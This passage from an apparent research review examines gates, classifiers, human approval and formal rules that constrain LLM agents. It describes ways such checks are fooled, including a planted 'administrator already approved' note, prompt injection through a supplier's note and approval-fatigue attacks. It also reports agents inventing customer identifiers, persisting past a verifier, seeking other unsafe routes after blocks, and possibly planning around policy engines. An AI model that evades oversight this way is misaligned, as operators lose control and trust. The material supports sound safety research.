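A judge built for one kind of violation may not recognise another. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks, with false blocks near 10% on both. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a system that checks actions in several stages, reports a similar problem with a classifier trained to spot planted instructions in text. When it was applied to every type of action, the classifier caused 14 of the 18 blocks among 50 legitimate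 actions.

AgentDojo's labels depend on who gave the instruction, and the judges didn't have that information. Ray's test on paired calls supplied it, and the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always rated the unauthorised call as riskier. The 3-billion-parameter model's 56.1% came mostly from ties, which count as half a success. It gave both calls the same score in 108 of 123 pairs. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) also compares identical operations with different authorisation. Three judges got both members of a pair right in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs, so some current judges can use this information well.

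Ray also tried to fool the judges by adding a short note to the text they read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. The note raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The test couldn't establish a change in either direction for the other three judges, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same note would have no effect on P2 or P3, because those gates never read the text.

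### Error rates published by laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the stronger judges that supervise their coding agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the action again, reasoning in writing before it decides. File reads and edits inside the project skip both stages.

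OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox.

| Judge | Violations in the test | Missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fast filter | 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 8.5% |
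| Anthropic's full system | The same 52 actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's full system | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI's reviewer | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests differ too much to rank the two companies. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, while OpenAI measured them on requests that its users had approved. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the test also includes deletions and tampering, OpenAI's reviewer misses 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra cases minor.

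These judges block far fewer acceptable actions than Ray's did, but they still let through violations that a counter would never miss. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to give deterministic guarantees.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history, but the classifier sometimes treated such a remark as permission. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test built around ambiguous permissions of this kind. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked about 20% of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses were edits that skip the classifier, but it still missed 70% of the violations in the category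 it does review. The test cases were deliberately hard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

What the judge reads affects both errors. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the explanations and results from swaying it toward approval, but it also means the classifier can't check where a detail such as a job number came from. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reviewer also reads tool outputs and the agent's updates. When Anthropic tried including the extra material, its classifier did worse on the actions that went too far. When Anthropic removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer violations but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Extra information can distract a particular judge even though it can't worsen the best possible rule.

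A judge that treats the user's messages as authority can also allow too much. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction for each test call in the user's message instead of the system prompt, auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but a stranger's text that the user pastes in may get the same authority.

Giving the judge the right extra information can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 23 models on synthetic tool calls and 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules made every model catch more violations and reduced false alarms for 21 of them. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of the 252 acceptable actions it needlessly interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells approval software, but Anthropic's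 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar effect. After outside testers at Apollo Research found attacks that got through, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### A blocked agent proposes something else

All these error rates were measured on actions that someone had already recorded or written. In use, blocking an action changes which actions reach the gate later, because a blocked agent usually tries something else.

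Ray measured this by running a small agent on AgentDojo tasks with and without a gate, for 949 runs in each condition.

| | No gate | Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls, harmful or not. In the simulated office, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the gate blocked 85% of calls there and cut completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The judge still did better than chance, since blocking the same share of calls at random in each setting would have left about 14 successful attacks, if each attack needed one call and the agent never retried. The other gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. That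 gate used both a larger model and a higher threshold, so the table doesn't show which model is the better judge.

Some attacks succeeded only with the gate on. In 389 runs that Ray matched by task and attack, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it on. The lighter gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it on. Blocking a call changed what the agent did next, and in some runs it then followed the attacker's instruction.

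An operator therefore can't use logs of ungated runs to predict how a gate will perform. Ray proves this with two imaginary systems that each make two proposals. In both, the first proposal is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every proposal the same score.

| The gate's decision on the first proposal | Second proposal in system A | Second proposal in system B |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Always acceptable | Always acceptable |
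| Block | Always acceptable | A violation half the time |

Without a gate, every first proposal goes through, so both systems produce the same logs. If the operator wants no violations, the gate has to block every first proposal, which wrongly blocks an average of 0.5 acceptable actions per run. In system A, the gate can then allow the second proposal. In system B, it has to block that one too, which doubles the average to one acceptable action per run. The bottom row of the table never occurs in the logs, so collecting more of them doesn't help the operator tell the systems apart, and the operator has to run the agent with the gate on.

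Even when a property depends on meaning, a gate can do better if it keeps a record, outside the model, of what it has blocked. In another of Ray's small models, a proposal that follows a block always gets the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low one. With the risk of a violation held to 5% per run, a gate that uses the earlier score blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for a gate with one fixed threshold.

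When an action is blocked, agents in use look for other routes, which may be acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. But one software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests, watching the agent continue by another method, and being unable to tell whether it still respected the limit. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues review an experiment in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked. The agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding rests on a single study.

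Anthropic and OpenAI both limit how many times an agent can keep trying after its actions are denied. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex stops the run after repeated denials. Counting denials outside the model limits how many chances the agent has to get an action past the judge that should have been denied.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

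A gate can also estimate how likely the run is to go wrong later. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving to fetch a parcel does not break this rule at first, but once the ten minutes are up, it is too late for the robot to get back.

An expert first picks a few relevant yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. In one example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, so ProbGuard puts the probability of that transition at 16.85%. It also adds a small constant to the count for every physically possible transition, so that those not yet recorded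 don't get a probability of zero.

ProbGuard uses these numbers to compute the chance of never reaching an unsafe state. For each state, it averages the possible next states' chances of staying safe, weighted by how likely each next state is. For example, if there is a 90% probability that the next state has a 99% chance of staying safe, and a 10% probability that it has a 50% chance, the current state's chance is 94.1%. ProbGuard intervenes when the current state's chance drops below a threshold.

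In tests with simulated household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the task completion seen without a monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted. In driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. As with any other judge, the threshold trades detection against false alarms.

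The prediction is the same for every run in the same state. If the expert's facts don't include how long the robot has been away, the monitor can't distinguish one minute from nine. The probabilities also come from recorded runs without interventions, so they may be wrong once ProbGuard starts interrupting the agent. And P1 still needs a judge to decide whether a file contains personal data before the monitor can estimate where that file will end up.

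### People as judges

Many agents ask the user for approval before doing anything risky. People understand context better than a small classifier, but an approval prompt often leaves out the context they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note tricks the agent into filling `report.csv` with individual invoice entries, and the agent requests approval to send the auditor that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, so a user who sees only this step has no reason to refuse.

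Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
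| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

People caught more unsafe requests when they saw more of the history, as we would expect of any judge with better information. The last two rows differ by 8 percentage points on unsafe requests, but with 20 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. With the best prompt, volunteers still approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests, even though each made only 12 decisions and the study was about approving requests.

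Real users see many more prompts, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. To test whether users read the requests, it had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

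Anthropic published these results to explain why auto mode would become the default, and the test favours the classifier in some ways. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in those sessions. It warned in an earlier article that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Still, a gap between 14% and 89% is too large to blame on the testers' indifference alone.

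The same data show that a tired reviewer adds little to a classifier. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same problem in reports of agents damaging or exposing users' files. User review played a part in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against software that learns from a user's past approvals, since those may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

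An attacker can exploit fatigue by triggering prompt after prompt. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this always worked against an imperfect approver when the number of prompts was unlimited, and about half the time when it was limited. Asking less often helped only if the remaining prompts covered the actions that mattered. People also seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. For P1, an operator could let the gate allow emails to approved recipients without asking, have the judge screen the rest, and show the user only the few that the judge flags, along with their text and the source of the data.

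## How much of real policies has been enforced, and at what cost

An airline that puts an agent on its help desk already has a policy for its staff. Some of the rules will be like P2, which software can check by comparing two numbers, and others like P1, which requires someone to judge what a text means. How much outside enforcement can do for the airline depends on the proportion of each kind.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that mix in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. As a stand-in for companies' own policies, they used those in benchmarks, which are public test sets for comparing agents.

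### Most benchmarks never state their rules

Hong and colleagues ran a keyword search for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and filtered the results down to 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents. Of these, 49 give the agent no safety rules. Another 19 give only a goal, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining what that means. Only seven state rules precise enough to check, and two of the seven have rules that apply to single tasks. Hong and colleagues couldn't classify the remaining five.

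The missing rules are hard to recover from the test data. In one task from a benchmark for sales agents, the agent is supposed to refuse to say whether a customer is a promising lead, because the answer would breach privacy. In another, it is supposed to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both tasks.

All five benchmarks with general rules test agents that do one kind of job with a few tools, so the results below are about narrow agents. It is much easier to list what an airline agent must not do than what an agent with a command line and an internet connection must not do.

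### Three policies, sentence by sentence

Four of the five benchmarks concern customer service. Hong and colleagues chose the most widely used of these, τ²-Bench, whose agent handles airline bookings, and CAR-bench, whose agent is a voice assistant in a car. They treated each sentence of the two benchmarks' policies as a possible requirement.

For a third field, they chose MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. It has no safety policy, so they had language models write one. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools that didn't mention enforcement. Another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, which starts from possible harms and works back to rules that would prevent them.

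They then set aside sentences that only give information, such as what a customer's profile contains, and requirements that no agent could meet through its own behaviour. They decided whether ordinary code could enforce each remaining requirement.

| Policy | Requirements | Exact check possible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
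| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The 74% depends heavily on how many medical rules the researchers sampled. For the two policies that people wrote, the share is 59 of 69, or 86%. Hong and colleagues consider 74% a lower bound, because someone may find a way to check rules that they couldn't. But they wrote no check for ten of the medical rules they counted as enforceable, because they lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Counting only rules with a working check gives 83 of 126, or 66%.

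The rules they couldn't turn into code fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral. Some forbid the agent from making things up. Some prescribe the course of a conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip. The rest depend on common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and people ask for compensation in many ways. An operator could use code to block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble" would get nothing.

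### How many of the checks need memory

Hong and colleagues sorted the 93 enforceable requirements by the kind of check they need. About two-thirds need only a test before a tool runs, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Most of the others need a fixed format for tool calls, a confirmation prompt that the software controls, or a standard text for the reply. Only five, all medical, need tracking of where data flows or rules about the order of steps, such as blocking every other tool until the user has logged in.

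The 5% figure shows that operators seldom have to build a new kind of record, because most of the facts are already in a database that the company keeps for other reasons. It doesn't show that only 5% of rules need memory. Checking who owns a ticket requires the booking database, and enforcing the rule against cancelling a departed flight requires both the database and a clock, so both checks use external state. A confirmation prompt has to store the customer's answer until the tool runs. Hong and colleagues don't count how many of their checks read stored facts.

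The benchmarks' own tools lacked even these basic checks. The airline's cancellation tool would cancel a flight that had already departed, and only an instruction in the agent's prompt prohibited this.

### Violations and completed tasks

Hong and colleagues ran each benchmark with and without enforcing the checks. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. In the runs without enforcement, the software still recorded each call that a check would have blocked.

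| Agent and setting | Runs with a violation, no enforcement | Tasks completed, no enforcement | Tasks completed, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline (50 tasks) | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5, airline (50 tasks) | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5, car (100 tasks) | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5, medical (300 tasks) | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| GPT-5, medical, hostile users (50 tasks) | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

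The newer model broke the airline's rules much less often than the older one, and models released since GPT-5 would probably do better still. But violations in one out of five runs, even when the model could see the rule, are far too many for a company that issues refunds.

The checks didn't reduce the number of completed tasks in any setting. The gains in the car and medical settings are statistically significant, but those on the airline tasks are not. In the medical setting, an agent without enforcement that wrote its own web requests instead of using the eight prepared tools completed 64% of tasks, and the gain over that agent is not significant either. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with an explanation helps because the agent would otherwise take the wrong action and stop.

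With enforcement on, the number of violations is zero by definition, since the checks refuse everything they count as a violation. That doesn't show that they count the right things. To verify ownership, the researchers gave the cancellation tool an extra argument, the customer's ID, and compared it with the ID of the ticket's owner. The agent fills in this argument, so if it looks up the ticket and copies the owner's ID, the check passes even when the user is someone else. A safer check would take the ID from a login record that the agent can't edit.

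### Two languages for writing rules

Hong and colleagues wrote their checks in ordinary code. Other researchers have built languages for such rules, so that an operator can add one without reprogramming the tools.

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment (event) above a set amount (condition), the software asks the user to confirm it (response). According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents that control a body in a simulated home, and each rule took milliseconds to check.

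Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, adds conditions on the tools' own data. One of its rules for a shop says that before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. Agent-C enforces such a rule as follows:

1. As the model writes a tool call, the software reads the unfinished text and works out which call it is becoming.
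2. It fetches the facts that the rules mention, such as the order's owner.
3. It translates the rules, the trace so far and the new call into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together) checks whether the rules can still hold.
4. If they can't, the software makes the model rewrite the offending part of the call. If the model runs out of attempts, an error message replaces the call.

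Companies that sell access to their models don't expose enough of the generation process for this. With those models, Agent-C checks each call after it is complete and has the model generate another if the call breaks a rule.

Kamath and colleagues compared four arrangements on τ-bench's simulated shop, using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each action against the written policy. The times are averages over the shop and a simulated airline.

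| Gate | Tasks with no violation | Tasks completed with no violation | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

The difference between the last two rows is some evidence that external state is useful. Kamath and colleagues say that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the tools' data, and report that it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. But they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and someone who knows AgentSpec better might have enforced more with it. The same model also completed slightly more of the airline tasks without a violation under AgentSpec (38.7%) than under Agent-C (35.8%).

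Making the model rewrite part of a call accounts for only some of Agent-C's advantage over AgentSpec. With the smaller Qwen3-8B in the shop, Agent-C reached 42.1% when it could do this and 36.5% when it could only request a new call, while AgentSpec reached 29.4%.

Stronger models gain less because they already break fewer rules. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 76.5% of tasks without a violation when unrestrained and 80.5% under Agent-C. GPT-5 went from 71.0% to 73.6%. The effect was larger when the simulated customer was trying to cheat. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden goal, for instance by sending a refund to a different account, in 5 of 17 such tasks without a gate and in none under Agent-C.

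Dantas and colleagues list Agent-C's delay as unquantified, but the table shows that tasks took 44% longer with it than with no gate. Some of the extra time may have gone into useful work, since the agent also finished twice as many tasks.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through complies with the rules as written, but the proof can't cover false information in the trace. For rules that require the customer's consent, they gave the agent a tool, `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer has agreed. As they describe it, nothing else checks whether the customer did. An agent that misreads "let me think about it" as a yes can record an approval and act on it, and the trace will show no violation.

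Someone also has to write the rules. Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy into Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B did exactly as well under the translation as under the handwritten version. But Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and its output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. GPT-4o is an old model and the task was different, but the danger is the same for any model, because a gate will enforce a mistranslated rule without flagging the error.

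### Permissions that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's task instead of a company's policy. Its rules list the tools the agent may use and the arguments it may give them, and Progent blocks anything not on the list. A language model writes the first list from the user's request and proposes a new one as results come in, so the list itself is the external state.

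Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The to-do items are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read emails and send Slack messages. A solver determines that the new permissions allow more than the old ones, and Progent asks for approval. Later the agent learns the user's Slack name, and Progent restricts messages to that name without asking, because this only removes permissions. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email, which again requires approval.

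On AgentDojo, the set of planted-instruction tests from earlier sections, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second test set, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before.

In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every new permission to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee that permissions never grow without approval stopped no attacks. The attacks mostly failed because the model that writes the lists didn't include the permissions the attacker needed, so the protection depended on a model's judgment rather than an exact check. When a person reviewed the first list and every later addition on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates added permissions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

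Progent also lets an organisation set fixed rules that the task's own list can't override. An airline could make its ban on cancelling departed flights one of these rules, if the condition can be written in terms of the tool's arguments.

### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

A gate can block every forbidden action while the agent still fails to change the customer's flight. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents, consider this gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks the most important finding about enforcement. Their evidence is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute the result to agents inventing customer identifiers to get past an authentication check once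 the proper route is closed.

The original paper, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation less than the survey suggests. It tested two small open-weight models on τ-bench. In the relevant condition, the model planned, proposed an action, and checked the proposal against the policy. If it rejected its own proposal, it had to try again.

| Model and setting | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier | Completed at all, no verifier | Completed at all, with verifier |
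|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The safe success rate (SSR) was close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier didn't lower it in any row. These figures contradict the survey's summary table, which lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". They show that this verifier had very little effect.

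The verifier was also inexact. It was the same small model that had proposed the action, and after three rejections in a row the software let the last proposal through. That happened in only 28 episodes, but it means the model could get past the check by persisting. The 94% is also puzzling because it comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where a separate audit still found a violation in nearly every task the model completed under the verifier. The verifier and the audit probably counted different things.

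The audit found invented identifiers, with no basis in the conversation or the data, in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes in the shop. In the paper's example, a customer wants to change a delivery address but is reluctant to give any personal details. The agent looks up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and Sah and colleagues report that the test environment accepted this and gave it access to an account. But this agent had no verifier, so it wasn't reacting to a blocked action. It made up a name because the customer hadn't given one.

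Sah and colleagues propose an exact check that would refuse any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session's tool results. It resembles the payee check that Kekatos and colleagues tested on bank transfers. The check needs a record of what the tools have returned and, for a name and postcode, would also need what the customer typed. Nobody ran it in the experiment. It would have stopped "John Doe", but the customer would still have had to identify herself before the agent could help her.

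Kamath and colleagues got very different results from the same benchmark. Under Agent-C, Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models, completed 42.1% of the shop's tasks without a violation. The two teams used different simulated customers and different definitions of a violation, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the gate. Still, gates clearly don't always produce a low rate of safe completion.

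The verifier added a lot of computation for what it achieved. It roughly doubled the number of calls to the model and increased the amount of text the model processed by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Rejections did little damage on their own. Across both versions of the verifier that Sah and colleagues tried, the agent completed 18.7% of the episodes in which the verifier rejected something and 21.3% of those in which nothing went wrong. It completed only 7.7% of the episodes with both a rejection and tool errors.

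Dantas and colleagues give the claim their lowest certainty rating, as they do for seven of the nine main claims in their survey, including the claim that gates like Agent-C achieve full compliance. They point to a newer benchmark where the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules, but that test had no gate. A gate's effect on completed tasks probably depends on whether the agent can find an acceptable alternative after a refusal. Hong and colleagues' agents could usually find one, but small models with a vague critic usually couldn't.

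### Four attacks with and without memory

None of these experiments isolates the effect of memory by comparing two gates that differ only in whether they keep a record. One developer tried this comparison in a small 2026 pilot with simulated email, code-hosting, server and payment services. It included four attacks, each made of steps that look harmless individually, and four similar but legitimate tasks.

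| Gate | Attacks that reached the forbidden outcome | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Checks each call alone | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Also checks the recorded history | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The gate without memory didn't stop any of the attacks. The fourth failed because the model gave up on it.

Four cases are too few to estimate how well such a gate works. Even if none of four attacks succeeds, the true success rate of similar attacks could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The gate could also block about half of all legitimate tasks and still have a 5% chance of letting these four through. If memory made no difference and three of the eight attacks on the two gates were bound to succeed, all three would be attacks on the gate without memory one time in 14 by chance.

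More runs of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the developer designed both the attacks and the gate, and we can already predict from the two-histories argument that a gate without memory will miss such attacks. A more useful test would use attacks from someone trying to beat the gate, and legitimate tasks that need the same tools and sensitive data.

### What each type of rule has cost

The table lists the measured effects and costs from this section and earlier ones. The rows come from different agents and tests, so they can't be ranked against one another.

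| Type of rule | Exact check | Memory needed | Measured effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tools and arguments this task needs | Yes, once someone has written the list | The current list | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% (Shi and colleagues) | Little change in completed tasks; 6% of updates need approval |
| Facts in the company's records, such as who owns a ticket | Yes | The records, and often a clock | Runs with a violation fell from 20–52% to zero, by definition (Hong and colleagues) | No fall in completed tasks |
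| Order of steps, such as logging in first | Yes | The session's trace | Tasks with a violation fell from 7–30% to zero for two leading models of 2025 (Kamath and colleagues) | 44% more time per task with Qwen3-32B |
| Facts from other sessions, such as an earlier authorisation | Yes | A record that outlasts the session | Successful attacks fell from 97.6% to 0.1%, on attacks built for the test (Wu and colleagues) | Clean tasks completed fell from 97.3% to 96.9% |
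| Where data came from | Yes, if the labels are right | Labels on all data the agent reads | Successful attacks fell from 152 to zero (FIDES) | Completed tasks fell from 84.3% to 50.0% |
| A person's approval | Only that a record of approval exists | The approval and what it covers | Volunteers refused 45–76% of unsafe requests (Hossain and colleagues) | 16–39 seconds per request; 8–14% of safe requests refused |
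| Meaning, such as personal data or consent | No, only a judge | Depends on the rule | Anthropic's classifier caught 83–94% of violations | 0.4% of acceptable actions blocked |

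## Whether outside enforcement can replace good aims in the model

All these results measure whether agents broke written rules. Enforcing the rules doesn't change what an agent is trying to achieve, and some alignment researchers consider this the deepest problem with relying on gates. They argue that a capable system with a bad aim will find the plan that best serves that aim within the rules, and that this plan may be almost as harmful as the one the rules were meant to stop.

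### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from the score of any plan that involves giving heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it looks for a new one. When they penalise all forced drugging by machines, it plans to pay people to do it.

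Suppose the AI chooses the highest-scoring plan from the set *A* of plans it can think of, and a patch rules out the plans in a set *B*. The AI then chooses the highest-scoring plan in *A* that is not in *B*. If some plans just outside *B* are nearly the same as those inside, the patch hardly changes the result. As the AI becomes more capable, *A* grows, but the patch still rules out only the plans in *B*.

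The argument depends on three conditions:

- The AI searches for ways to reach a goal, so another plan can take the place of a blocked one.
- Nobody can list all the plans that resemble the blocked one. In tic-tac-toe, we can check every square and confirm that none does the same job as the centre, but we can't do this for ways of drugging someone.
- The designers can't define exactly what they want. Chess is complicated too, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition.

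Arbital also points out that people often behave this way. When a law bans a profitable practice, they usually switch to a similar one that barely complies.

The original argument is about penalties inside the AI's own goal. An outside gate is stronger. A plan that scores 500 and loses 100 points to a penalty still beats one that scores 300, but a gate blocks it whatever its score. The programmers in the story also can no longer edit the AI's goal once it is capable enough to resist, while an operator can change a gate's rules without changing the AI. Even with a gate, the AI can still search for another plan.

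In a comment on the article, a critic argues that sensible people won't build a system that maximises a goal with a list of exceptions, because the design "looks totally doomed". The counterargument is that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something anyway. Today's agents look for alternatives when a gate refuses an action, though this behaviour doesn't settle the dispute.

When a rule blocks an agent's action, its search for another way to do the task is often useful. OpenAI's Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials, and a user whose agent gave up at every denial would get little done. Whether the nearest unblocked strategy is harmful depends on the agent's aim and on what the rules leave out.

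### When the rules leave something out

Suppose a company tells a purchasing agent to cut costs, limits payments to $500 a day for each supplier (P2), and allows payments to only 20 approved suppliers. The agent moves all its orders to the cheapest approved supplier, whose ladders break. The agent has followed every rule, because none of them covers the quality of the ladders.

The spending cap still holds under this failure. However bad the agent's aim, at most 20 × $500 = $10,000 can leave the account each day, and the company can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the model. Permissions, revocations and required approvals also hold, as long as the rule expresses what the company wants. The requirement to spend the money well does not hold, because the rules only partly describe it.

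Arbital concludes that an AI should be limited to approved categories of action, rather than allowed to do anything not on a list of bans. Progent's lists of permitted tools and arguments follow this principle. An omission from a list of permissions can stop the agent from completing a legitimate task, whereas an omission from a list of bans can let it do harm. But a broad permission still leaves room for bad aims. "May send email" covers any email, whereas "may pay the electricity company up to $200" leaves little room for misuse.

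### When the system understands the rules better than their authors

Kaptein and colleagues admit that their framework assumes agents don't model the policy engine and plan around it. They consider this reasonable for current agents, which they say have no lasting model of themselves and no incentive to get around the rules, but call the assumption "fragile". An agent with long-term memory, access to its own policy scores and a task that conflicts with the rules could learn to take steps that each score low but together reach a forbidden outcome.

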